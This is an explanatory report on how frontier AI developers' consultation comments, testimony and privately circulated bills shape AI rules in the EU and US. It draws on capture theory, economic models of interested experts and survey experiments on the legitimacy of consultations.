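# How AI developers' comments and expert testimony shape frontier AI rules: evidence on legitimacy and capture

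## How developers' submissions reach rule-makers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, called developers here ("providers" in EU law), train these models, and governments in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate them. Developers take part in making the rules by answering consultations, attending workshops, testifying before legislatures, writing to lawmakers about bills and sometimes drafting bills of their own. Any such written or spoken input to a rule-maker is a submission.

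Regulators need submissions because developers hold much of the relevant knowledge, such as how they trained a model, what their own tests found and what a proposed safety test would cost to run. Officials often learn these things only from the developer. But the developer also has a financial stake in what officials conclude, which gives it a reason to select and present facts in its favor.

The gap in knowledge is wide in the United States. CAISSI, the small centre in the Commerce Department that assesses new AI models, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that in November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Developers do not always want to keep the gap open. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give the centre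 more money and support.

### What the rules require

Binding rules for frontier AI exist in the EU and in some US states. Three laws come up repeatedly in debates about developers' influence:

- The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.
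- California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, sets up a state channel for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

All three use computing power to identify the models they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The two state laws start at 10²⁶ operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

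Developers' submissions also matter after a law passes, when much of the detail is settled. The EU set out providers' duties in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Under Article 53 of the AI Act (European Commission), a provider may rely on an approved code to show compliance until a formal European standard replaces it. A provider that does not follow the code must prove compliance another way. New York has given its new oversight office broad power to write further rules. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, based partly on outside input (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

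### The channels, from the most open to the least

US federal agencies normally make binding rules through notice and comment. Under section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the agency publishes the proposed rule, or a description of the issues, together with its legal authority. Any interested person may then send in "written data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider this material and issue the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Most agencies post the comments on a public website (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). The statute does not expressly require agencies to reply, but courts require them to answer each significant comment, meaning one that raises a point that could affect the decision.

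The exceptions are large, and several affect AI rules. An agency can skip the procedure for military and foreign affairs functions, government contracts, and general statements of policy, or when it finds good cause. Agencies can therefore issue guidance on AI without a comment period. Many agencies invite comments on exempt rules anyway. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, describes and encourages this practice in its guide to the *Administrative Procedure Act*.

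In a request for information, a government asks for written input on a topic but need not produce a rule afterwards. The White House science office used one in February 2025 to prepare its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal priorities. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited anyone to submit one response of up to 15 pages. Officials promised only to take the comments "into consideration". Respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution. This makes influence harder to trace, because a company's sentence could appear in the plan without a source. The federal research coordination office NITRD (2025) published 10,068 of the responses.

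Publication is less reliable elsewhere. Tran and colleagues had to file freedom-of-information requests to obtain 146 comments on AI that agencies had not posted. Calls for comment also cover technical documents that may later shape how companies test their models. In November 2026 the US standards agency published a draft on measuring how far AI increases what its users can do, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

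Consultation workshops let participants talk with the people drafting the rules. The EU's Code of Practice is the main example. The European Commission received almost 430 submissions in an opening consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting in September 2024. Only eligible stakeholders who had signed up by 25 August could take part. The plenary split into four working groups led by independent experts as Chairs and Vice-Chairs, and participants could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

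As the main addressees of the code, providers could also attend separate workshops and discuss each draft directly with the Chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced that these sessions would run under Chatham House rules, so participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. Other plenary participants would receive high-level minutes, from which they could learn roughly what the providers discussed but not which company had asked for what. The European Commission said that by the third draft the Chairs were also planning to invite civil society organisations and downstream companies to discussions. No rule required the Chairs to answer each comment, but anyone could see from the published drafts which provisions had changed.

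The public can watch legislative hearings, but only witnesses chosen by the committee can testify. The committee publishes their written statements and usually a recording or transcript. Nobody has to respond to their arguments. Testimony may still matter a good deal, because a hearing early in a debate can settle how lawmakers picture the technology before anyone drafts a clause. A list of amendments would not show such influence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 with this kind of influence in mind. It sorts the participants by the interest they represented (industry, academia, media, government or civil society) and looks for assumptions about AI that dominated the discussion.

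Anyone can write to a legislator about a bill, though the legislator may ignore the letter. How much of it the public sees depends on the legislature. In California, official bill analyses name the groups behind a bill. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists three for SB 53, all of them advocacy organisations rather than developers: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. These analyses usually give names and short summaries, while the full letters are kept in the files of committees and members' offices.

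Privately circulated drafts are even harder to follow. A company writes the text of a law and shows it to lawmakers who agree to a meeting. In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been privately showing members of Congress a bill that would let the federal government block dangerous models. The company confirmed the report the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A spokesperson said the bill followed proposals the company had already published, CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The general ideas were therefore public, but the statutory wording was not, and other groups had no chance to comment on it before lawmakers saw it.

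Governments can be equally private. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), describes an informal process without published criteria or timelines. Until the framework is released, outsiders cannot compare it with developers' requests.

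When someone challenges a rule in court, developers can also submit an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. These briefs are normally public, which makes them much more transparent than a private draft. Access is narrower, however, because there must already be a lawsuit and a private filer may need the court's permission. The judges decide the case between the parties and do not have to respond to the brief.

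### Alignment, influence and capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition but treats industry participation as an important part of policymaking. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defined capture much more broadly, as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any form. The narrower definition is more useful for judging submissions, because the broader one would count even a company's correction of an arithmetic error in a draft as capture.

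*Law Proofing the Future* also gives the standard reason to expect capture, which is that a few companies have a great deal at stake in a rule and the resources to fight over it, while the public's interest is spread thinly across millions of people. Fast-moving technology and unequal information make this worse. A more specific worry is information capture, in which a party gains control over a rule through the volume or complexity of the information it supplies. Tran and colleagues trace this idea to the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. An agency that cannot check hundreds of pages of technical argument may defer to whoever wrote them. Capture can also produce strict rules, since an established firm may gain from them if newcomers are less able to afford compliance.

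Legitimacy is how acceptable a rule is to the people it affects. Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from who takes part, throughput legitimacy, which comes from how fairly the process runs, and output legitimacy, which comes from how well the result works. The same decision can raise one kind and lower another. The EU's provider workshops, for example, may have raised the code's output legitimacy by making it more workable, but lowered its throughput legitimacy because other participants saw only summary minutes.

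Evidence of capture must show that a company influenced a rule, meaning that the rule would have been different without the company's efforts. It isn't enough that the rule contains what the company wanted. New York's 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act shows how hard influence is to establish. Legislators replaced a computing-power test for "large" developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers had reason to welcome lower penalties. But legislators could also have wanted to match California's law regardless of developers' efforts, because companies find it easier to comply with two similar laws. The final text is consistent with either explanation, or both.

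Companies may also ask for things they expect to get anyway, and other groups may ask for the same things. For such reasons, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, argues that a match between a company's requests and the final rule is not enough to establish capture, and he proposes a stricter test. An agency's acknowledgement of a comment is also weak evidence of influence. In Love's study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues summarise, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Influence can also be overlooked, since a company that dislikes a final rule may still have stopped a stricter one.

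Influence also differs from capture. Suppose a developer shows that a proposed safety test gives different results each time an agency runs it on the same model, and the agency adopts a better test. The developer has changed the rule, and the public has gained. A change is capture only if it serves the industry at the public's expense, and showing that requires a view of what the public interest was. People who fear catastrophic accidents and people who fear losing useful technology will often judge the same amendment differently.

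Capture can also result in no rule at all. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, who worried about a lack of AI regulation as well as weak regulation. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions get attention, as a channel for industry influence, and 13 named advocacy. A study of formal submissions alone would miss much of the influence these experts described.

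### What each kind of evidence can show

Some researchers use formal models to work out when a regulator can learn from an expert who has a stake in the answer. The results suggest what conditions to look for in a real agency, such as whether officials can check the expert's claims. Other researchers run survey experiments, in which they give people randomly varied descriptions of a process and ask whether they accept the outcome. These experiments can isolate the effect of, say, industry participation on perceived legitimacy, but whether people accept a rule doesn't show whether it is a good one.

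Content studies show what companies and others are willing to put in writing. Tran and colleagues, for instance, extracted the cited evidence from 2,664 comments in 40 federal proceedings on AI. Tracing what happened after submission requires other data. Statistical studies of rule changes compare requests with final rules across many cases and can show whether some groups get what they ask for more often. They don't establish why, since agencies may have agreed with those groups from the start. Comparing successive drafts of one document gives better evidence of cause, because it shows when each change was made and which round of feedback it followed. This method works best where both the drafts and the feedback are public.

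Hearing records show who was invited and which ideas went unchallenged. For private meetings and draft bills, researchers rely mostly on interviews and press reports. These cover events that no docket records, but they depend on memory, leaks and the motives of their sources. Statutes and court decisions establish what officials must do with a submission and what happens to a rule if they ignore it.

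## When a regulator can learn from an interested expert

An expert with a stake in a decision can still give useful advice if the expert and the decision-maker want roughly the same thing. Economists have worked out how much the decision-maker can still learn as their interests diverge, and much depends on whether the decision-maker can check the advice. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most earlier theory into two groups: models in which experts can withhold evidence but cannot lie, and models in which they can say anything without penalty. Developers' submissions contain both evidence that a regulator can check, such as a safety test it can rerun, and claims that it cannot easily check, such as a prediction that the test will delay new products by six months.

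### Claims that the regulator cannot check

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed what economists call cheap talk, messages that do not directly affect either side's payoff and that the listener cannot verify. An expert who knows a fact sends a message about it to a decision-maker, who then takes an action that affects them both. The decision-maker cannot promise in advance how it will respond. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, the expert divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected incorrect statements in the original proof in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem stands.

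Suppose a regulator must choose how strict a safety rule should be, on a scale from 0 (no requirement) to 1 (the strictest possible). The right level depends on technical facts that only the developer knows, and the regulator initially considers every level equally likely to be right. The developer always wants a rule 0.1 looser than the right one. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule chosen and the rule it wants.

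The developer cannot credibly report an exact number. If the regulator accepted the reported figure, a developer that knew the right level was 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the rule it wanted. If the regulator expected this and added 0.1 to every figure, the developer would subtract 0.2, and so on.

A vaguer message can work. Let the developer say only whether the right level is above or below some cutoff *t*. After "below", the regulator's best choice is the middle of the lower interval, *t*/2. After "above", it is the middle of the upper interval, (1 + *t*)/2. The developer will answer truthfully on both sides of the cutoff only if, exactly at the cutoff, it doesn't care which of the two rules it gets. At that point it wants *t* − 0.1, so this value must lie halfway between the two rules:

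*t* − 0.1 = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + 0.25

which gives *t* = 0.7. The regulator sets the rule at 0.35 if it hears "below 0.7" and at 0.85 if it hears "above 0.7". A developer that knows the right level is 0.75 would like 0.65. It can't have that, but 0.85 is closer to 0.65 than 0.35 is, so it truthfully says "above".

For an interval of length *L*, the regulator's average squared error is *L*²/12. With no message, the interval has length 1 and the error is 1/12, or 0.083. With the message, the error is 0.7 × 0.7²/12 + 0.3 × 0.3²/12 = 0.031. The developer also gains, because its expected loss is always the regulator's error plus 0.1², so it falls from 0.093 to 0.041.

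No finer message is possible here. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, use the same set-up and show that neighbouring intervals must differ in length by four times the bias, meaning the gap between what the two sides want. With a bias of 0.1 the difference is 0.4, and three such intervals cannot fit between 0 and 1. A smaller bias allows more intervals. A larger one pushes the cutoff up, since *t* = 0.5 + 2 × bias, until at 0.25 the cutoff reaches 1 and "above" no longer describes any possible case. From then on the developer can say nothing credible. Their formulas give these values:

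| How much looser a rule the developer wants | Most messages it can credibly choose between | Regulator's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |

In the example, the regulator learns more from "above 0.7" than from "below 0.7". The first message leaves a range only 0.3 wide, so the regulator's rule is off by at most 0.15, while the second leaves a range of 0.7 and a possible error of 0.35. The more informative message is the one that goes against the developer's interest. An official who knows that a developer prefers loose rules should therefore learn more from the developer's admission that a strict rule is necessary than from its assurance that a loose one is enough.

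These results assume that the developer's preferred rule depends on the facts. A developer that always wants the loosest possible rule cannot credibly advise on how strict the rule should be, but it may still be able to compare two requirements. Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2024), give the example of a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale. The seller can honestly say which good is better, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, a developer that dislikes two proposed tests equally can credibly say which one finds more faults. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile. If one test is slightly cheaper to run, the developer has a reason to recommend that one.

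An expert's bias can also change with public news. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager advises headquarters on how much factory capacity to build, and the manager's wish for a bigger division grows when demand looks strong. If a public study fully revealed future demand, the manager could credibly report which of five levels local conditions were at when demand was weak, but could credibly report nothing about them when it was strong. A developer may likewise become a less reliable adviser on safety rules when its market is booming, because delay then costs it more.

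A regulator can also use the developer's knowledge without asking for it. Suppose the regulator in the worked example promises to accept any level the developer chooses, as long as it is at least 0.1. The rule is then never more than 0.1 away from the right level, and the expected squared error drops to about 0.009. California's SB 53 is somewhat similar, since developers write their own safety frameworks within limits the law sets. The promise is hard to keep, because a developer that chooses 0.5 reveals that the right level is 0.6, and the regulator will then want to tighten the rule.

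### Evidence that the regulator can check

Regulators can learn far more from developers that cannot fake evidence, even if they can hide it. Milgrom (1981) modelled this situation as a "persuasion game" in *Good News and Bad News* and gave a regulated firm and its regulator as one example. Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and may publish its score or keep quiet. If everyone kept quiet, the regulator would assume each developer had scored the average, 50. Developers with scores above 50 would then publish to show they were better than average. The regulator would now infer that silent developers scored 25 on average, so those above 25 would publish as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish.

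Milgrom's result requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the regulator can detect when a developer is withholding something and then assumes the worst. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) similarly concludes that a decision-maker may get all the information from a single interested party if it thinks strategically and knows both the relevant variables and that party's preferences.

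Frontier AI regulators often lack this knowledge, because a developer decides which internal tests to run and need not list them all. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling stops when the listener is unsure what the speaker knows, since a witness who says little may be hiding something or may not know. One of its examples is Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives in giving testimony were still unclear ten years later.

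In the safety test example, suppose the regulator believes there is a 50% chance that a developer ran the test, and a developer that didn't run it can't prove that. Some silent developers are now untested, and their models would score 50 on average. In equilibrium, the regulator treats a silent developer as if it had scored about 41, so every developer that scored less than 41 stays silent. If the regulator is 90% sure that the developer ran the test, the figure falls to about 24. If it is certain, the figure falls to zero and full unravelling returns.

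A rule that makes a particular test compulsory can reveal results even if it doesn't require developers to publish them, as long as everyone knows that the tests took place. But a developer could still run 20 versions of the test and submit only the best result, and a regulator that did not know about the other 19 would be too optimistic.

### Rival experts

An opponent may supply the evidence that a developer leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between interested parties does not generally bring out all the facts, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed. According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, the condition is that whatever the facts are, someone who knows them must want them known. The developer would then present any evidence that favours a loose rule and a safety organisation any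 that favours a strict one, so the regulator would not need to guess what the developer had withheld.

A regulator can rely on a developer's opponents to supply evidence the developer leaves out only if they have that evidence, and in frontier AI they may not. A safety organisation can test released models but not unreleased ones, and it usually cannot see a developer's internal results. Another developer may have similar results but also want a loose rule. Government testing centres and employees who report problems can provide part of the missing evidence because they have access without the same commercial interest.

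In theory, rival experts can help a regulator even when nobody can verify what they say. Wolitzky describes a regulator that asks two equally informed experts the same question and, if their answers differ, chooses an outcome that both dislike. Neither expert then gains from being the only one to lie. An agency that must give public reasons for its rule could hardly carry out this threat.

People also communicate less than the theory allows. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson ran laboratory experiments in which senders could, in theory, reveal everything. They did so in particular settings, but partial information was the norm. Senders exaggerated, and receivers used different rules of thumb to interpret what they said. A regulator that averages a developer's low number and a critic's high one may therefore learn less than it could from either party's checkable evidence.

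### Influence without persuasion

Submissions can also affect a rule without changing what anyone believes. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), which Carpenter and Moss (2014) cite in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them because lobbying is a form of help. A legislator has a small staff, limited hours and many issues to work on. A lobbyist who provides research, draft text and estimates of likely votes makes one of those issues easier to pursue, so the legislator does more on it. Giving the same help to an opponent would only strengthen the opposition. A finished draft bill, like the one Anthropic showed to members of Congress in 2026, is a large subsidy in this sense.

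The theory's main weakness is that Hall and Deardorff take legislators' goals as given. That assumption suits an old dispute such as tobacco taxes better than frontier AI, where many lawmakers are still forming a view and a developer may influence their goals as well as help with their work. The theory also fits agencies less well than legislatures, since agency officials often have to write a rule whether or not anyone helps them.

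George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) concludes that, in general, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for ..." (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*). Two of his examples were occupational licences and state limits on truck weights. In the theory, as *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* summarises it, politicians grant favourable rules to powerful industries to improve their own chances of re-election. The public fails to stop them partly because, as Engstrom (2013) notes, some groups find it harder than others to organise. For example, a rule might give three companies $3 million each and cost ten million users $1 each. Users would lose $1 million more in total than the companies gain, but no user would write a comment to save $1.

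A developer's call for strict rules is convincing as a statement against interest if the rules would hurt the developer. But under Stigler's theory, the call may serve the developer's interest if the rules would hurt its smaller competitors more, and the regulator should then give it no extra weight.

Stigler's test for capture is flawed because it deduces the purpose of a law from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In one example they give, the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes to US limits on cotton dust in factories once they complied with them, and he inferred that the firms valued the cost as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing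 US law could also explain why the limits stayed in place. They add that most of the recent alarm about capture concerns weak or missing regulation, which they call corrosive capture, whereas Stigler expected industries to seek regulation.

In Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture (2010), a company pays no fee for extra pages, but each one takes time from the officials who have to deal with it and the smaller groups trying to follow the proceeding. Some of those groups give up, and the company's account may end up as the only one anybody has worked through in detail. This can happen even if every page is accurate.

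Wagner's mechanism is hard to tell apart from real complexity, because everyone writes long submissions on a difficult subject. It also depends on a duty to respond, so it fits notice and comment better than a request for information. The evidence on AI is mixed so far. Tran and colleagues found little support for information capture through written comments alone, but nine of the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named information management as a channel of industry influence. Language models may change the balance by reducing the work of reading long submissions as well as writing them. Tran and colleagues used one to extract the citations they studied.

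### Carpenter's test for capture

To show that capture has happened in a particular case, researchers need a standard of proof. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, criticises several generations of research for stopping at a correlation between government decisions and an industry's wishes. Carpenter and Moss instead ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
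2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action by the industry, with the intent to bring about the shift, that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Under a hypothetical law, an agency must require safety tests for AI models that could seriously help cyberattackers. The agency's draft rule covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer comments that models of that size are harmless and proposes a threshold of 10²⁶ instead, which the agency adopts.

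The researcher first defines the public interest. In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests using the purpose that legislators wrote into the statute. Here, the rule should cover every model that gives attackers serious help and as few others as possible. Critics could object that this definition leaves out biological risks or the cost of testing, and the researcher would have to defend the choice.

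The higher threshold does not by itself show a shift away from that interest. To find out, somebody has to test the models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. If none of them helps attackers, the final rule serves the statute's purpose better than the draft did, the developer has supplied useful information, and the charge of capture is wrong. But if two of the five models in this range give attackers serious help, the rule has moved away from the statute's purpose and towards the developer's interest in avoiding tests.

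The developer's comment shows that it acted, but intent and cause need further evidence. Carpenter and Moss require that the industry "actively and knowingly" push a rule away from the public interest. Internal results showing that the developer knew its own smaller model could help attackers would be strong evidence of intent. An honest mistake about the model would not meet the requirement. The agency might also have chosen 10²⁶ to match California and New York, or because university researchers recommended it, rather than because of the comment. Staff memos and drafts from before and after the comment could help separate these explanations.

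If the case meets all three requirements, the remedy depends on the degree of capture. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the regulation has lost some of its value but still leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would gain from abolishing or completely replacing the regulation. A threshold of 10²⁶ that still covered the most dangerous models would probably be weak capture, and the sensible response would be to lower the threshold.

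The same test would also apply if a large developer proposed a threshold low enough to cover newcomers' harmless models. The researcher would look for models that the rule covers without good reason, and for evidence that the developer wanted its rivals to bear the cost.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, because companies rarely leave proof of intent. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry into the US airline market, the closest American example of proven capture, but they find the evidence of industry action and intent incomplete even there. The standard also excludes many cases of cultural capture, in which officials gradually adopt an industry's way of thinking through repeated contact. Such cases count only if companies set out to shape officials' thinking for private gain and the public suffered as a result. For frontier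 AI, intent will be hardest to prove where developers make their case in private.

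## What makes a consultation legitimate: theory and survey experiments

Even if a government learns a lot from developers, people may refuse to accept the resulting rule. They may object to who took part (input legitimacy), what officials did with the advice (throughput legitimacy), or the rule itself (output legitimacy). Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt added throughput. In *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, Beyers and Arras (2020) explain that throughput legitimacy depends on whether officials hear a range of groups, let those groups discuss the issue with each other, and show the public how they reached a decision.

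The White House's 2025 request for information on its AI Action Plan had high input legitimacy because anyone could respond, but low throughput legitimacy because officials did not have to answer the responses or credit any text they reused. A poorly run consultation can still lead to good policy, so the plan's output legitimacy is a separate question.

A rule can be legitimate in a moral sense, meaning that the rule-makers have a right to make it and people ought to accept it, or in a descriptive sense, meaning that people do accept it. Suppose an agency announces that a committee of developers and consumer groups advised it on a safety rule, when in fact officials copied the rule from one developer's letter and never read the committee's advice. If the public believes the announcement, most people may accept the process, but it still isn't legitimate in the moral sense.

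Survey experiments measure only what people accept. Beyers and Arras point out that this has a disturbing implication in their own work, because citizens mostly learn about consultations from officials and the news media, which makes them vulnerable to manipulation.

### How a business-heavy consultation affects acceptance

Beyers and Arras gave 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 company leaders one of five versions of an invented newspaper article. In every version, the European Environment Agency proposed to require organic packaging for all food, which would cut pollution but raise costs for companies and shoppers. Only the account of the consultation differed. Respondents then rated the way the agency had made the decision and, separately, the decision itself. Their average ratings of the procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

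| Consultation described in the article | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Committee of business groups only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Committee of citizen groups only | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Committee of business and citizen groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Open public consultation | 0.44 | 0.39 |

In Beyers and Arras's survey experiment, citizens rated a business-only committee no higher than no consultation. Adding citizen groups to the committee raised citizens' rating by 0.16. Company leaders also rated the mixed committee highest, but fewer than 50 of them read each version, and the difference between their ratings of the mixed and business-only committees was not statistically significant. Only 4.4% of the companies contacted took part, so the leaders who answered may not be typical.

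Beyers and Arras expected open consultation to do best because anyone can take part. Citizens may have preferred the mixed committee because they knew both sides were represented, whereas an open call does not guarantee that both sides will respond. If the same holds for AI, an agency would gain more acceptance by showing that developers and their critics both took part than by announcing how many comments it received.

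The type of consultation had no significant effect on what people thought of the decision itself. Citizens rated it at about 0.7 and company leaders at about 0.6 in all five groups. Consultation may still have an indirect effect, through people's opinion of the procedure. Among the most right-wing citizens, who tended to like the regulation least, predicted acceptance of the decision was 0.36 for those with a low opinion of the procedure and 0.80 for those with a high one. Among the most left-wing citizens, the gap was much smaller, at 0.72 versus 0.91. A fair procedure may therefore matter most to people who dislike the result. But Beyers and Arras could not assign opinions of the procedure at random, and people who like a decision often think well of how officials made it.

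Few governments would openly hear only one side. *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making* (Rasmussen and Reher, 2022) examines what happens when both sides attend but one outnumbers the other. In 2019, Rasmussen and Reher surveyed about 3,000 people in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. Each person read two short accounts of parliamentary decisions, one on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and one on limits to sugar in drinks.

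The accounts varied at random in which groups parliament had invited to a hearing: equal numbers of business groups and "cause groups" (environmental or consumer organisations), more of one type than the other, or neither. They also varied in whether the proposal passed, which groups got the result they wanted and what the public thought. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether the process was fair, was democratic and took all relevant views into account.

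Compared with inviting equal numbers of business and cause groups, a business majority lowered the average rating by 0.49 points, a cause-group majority lowered it by 0.33, and inviting neither type lowered it by 0.95. The drop for a business majority is about an eighth of the scale's range. In Belgium, removing citizen groups from the committee lowered ratings by about a sixth of the range.

The penalty depended on how rich and representative people thought each type of group was. In the British and American samples, people who thought business and cause groups were equally rich and equally representative of society hardly cared which type dominated. Those who saw business groups as much richer, or as much less representative, rated a business majority 0.8 to 1.0 points below a cause-group majority. People who regard AI developers as rich and unrepresentative may therefore react more strongly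 than average to a hearing full of developers.

Rasmussen and Reher also tested whether a favorable outcome for the outnumbered side would restore the lost legitimacy, and found no significant evidence that it did. When only the business groups got the outcome they wanted, the legitimacy penalty for a business majority grew by about 0.13 points. If the same holds for frontier AI, a strict final rule would not necessarily make up for a hearing dominated by developers, and a lenient rule would make the hearing seem less legitimate.

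People's opinions of the policy affected their ratings of the process more than which side had the majority. Someone who strongly favoured the decision rated the process about 0.65 points higher than someone who strongly opposed it. A business majority lowered ratings by less than this, while inviting neither type of group lowered them by more.

Other research is mixed on whether consultation makes decisions themselves more acceptable. Rasmussen and Reher describe laboratory experiments from 2010 in which Terwel and colleagues asked students about a fictional advisory body on storing carbon dioxide underground. The students accepted the body's decision less readily when only environmental groups or only industry had a voice. But Beyers and Arras cite a survey of stakeholder organisations by Agné and colleagues (2015), who did not find that consultation made global governance more legitimate.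 Beyers and Arras also cite experiments in which telling people more about how officials reached a decision had no effect on acceptance or reduced it.

### Whom people trust on AI rules

People may be more willing to defer to industry on a technical subject such as safety tests for AI models, which are harder to understand than packaging, hybrid cars or sugary drinks. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people are suspicious of AI developers' motives but do not want to exclude them.

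The most direct question comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which asked 1,690 US adults about the regulations that AI companies have proposed. Of the respondents, 43% said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were unsure. The wording may have raised the 43% figure a little, because that answer included an explanation of how companies could benefit, by favouring established firms and blocking competition.

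*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports on an Ada Lovelace Institute poll of 1,928 adults in Britain. In the poll, 51% said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. In the United States, 61% of respondents to a January 2026 poll for the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2026) said that tech companies had too much influence in Washington. People with these views may suspect that a rule favours industry, however the consultation was run.

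Americans appear to want advice from people outside the companies. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% of 2,000 adults surveyed named academic and non-profit AI researchers and international bodies among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. Developers scored significantly lower. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, but a Gallup survey also found a preference for outside experts. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves.

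The same Gallup respondents were much more open to companies as rule-makers. They could choose more than one answer, and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set of rules, while 54% wanted the government to write them. Only 16% would let each company make its own. In another Verasight poll, 43% gave companies the main responsibility for AI safety, 28% gave it to the government and 26% to an independent body. Those who chose companies may not trust them, and may instead want them to pay for any harm they cause. In the June survey, 49% said the government should have the final say in a safety dispute, and 15% said the companies should.

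An experiment on AI rules also found only a modest preference for government over company authority. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation. Giving authority to government rather than companies had about a quarter of that effect. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and respondents in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

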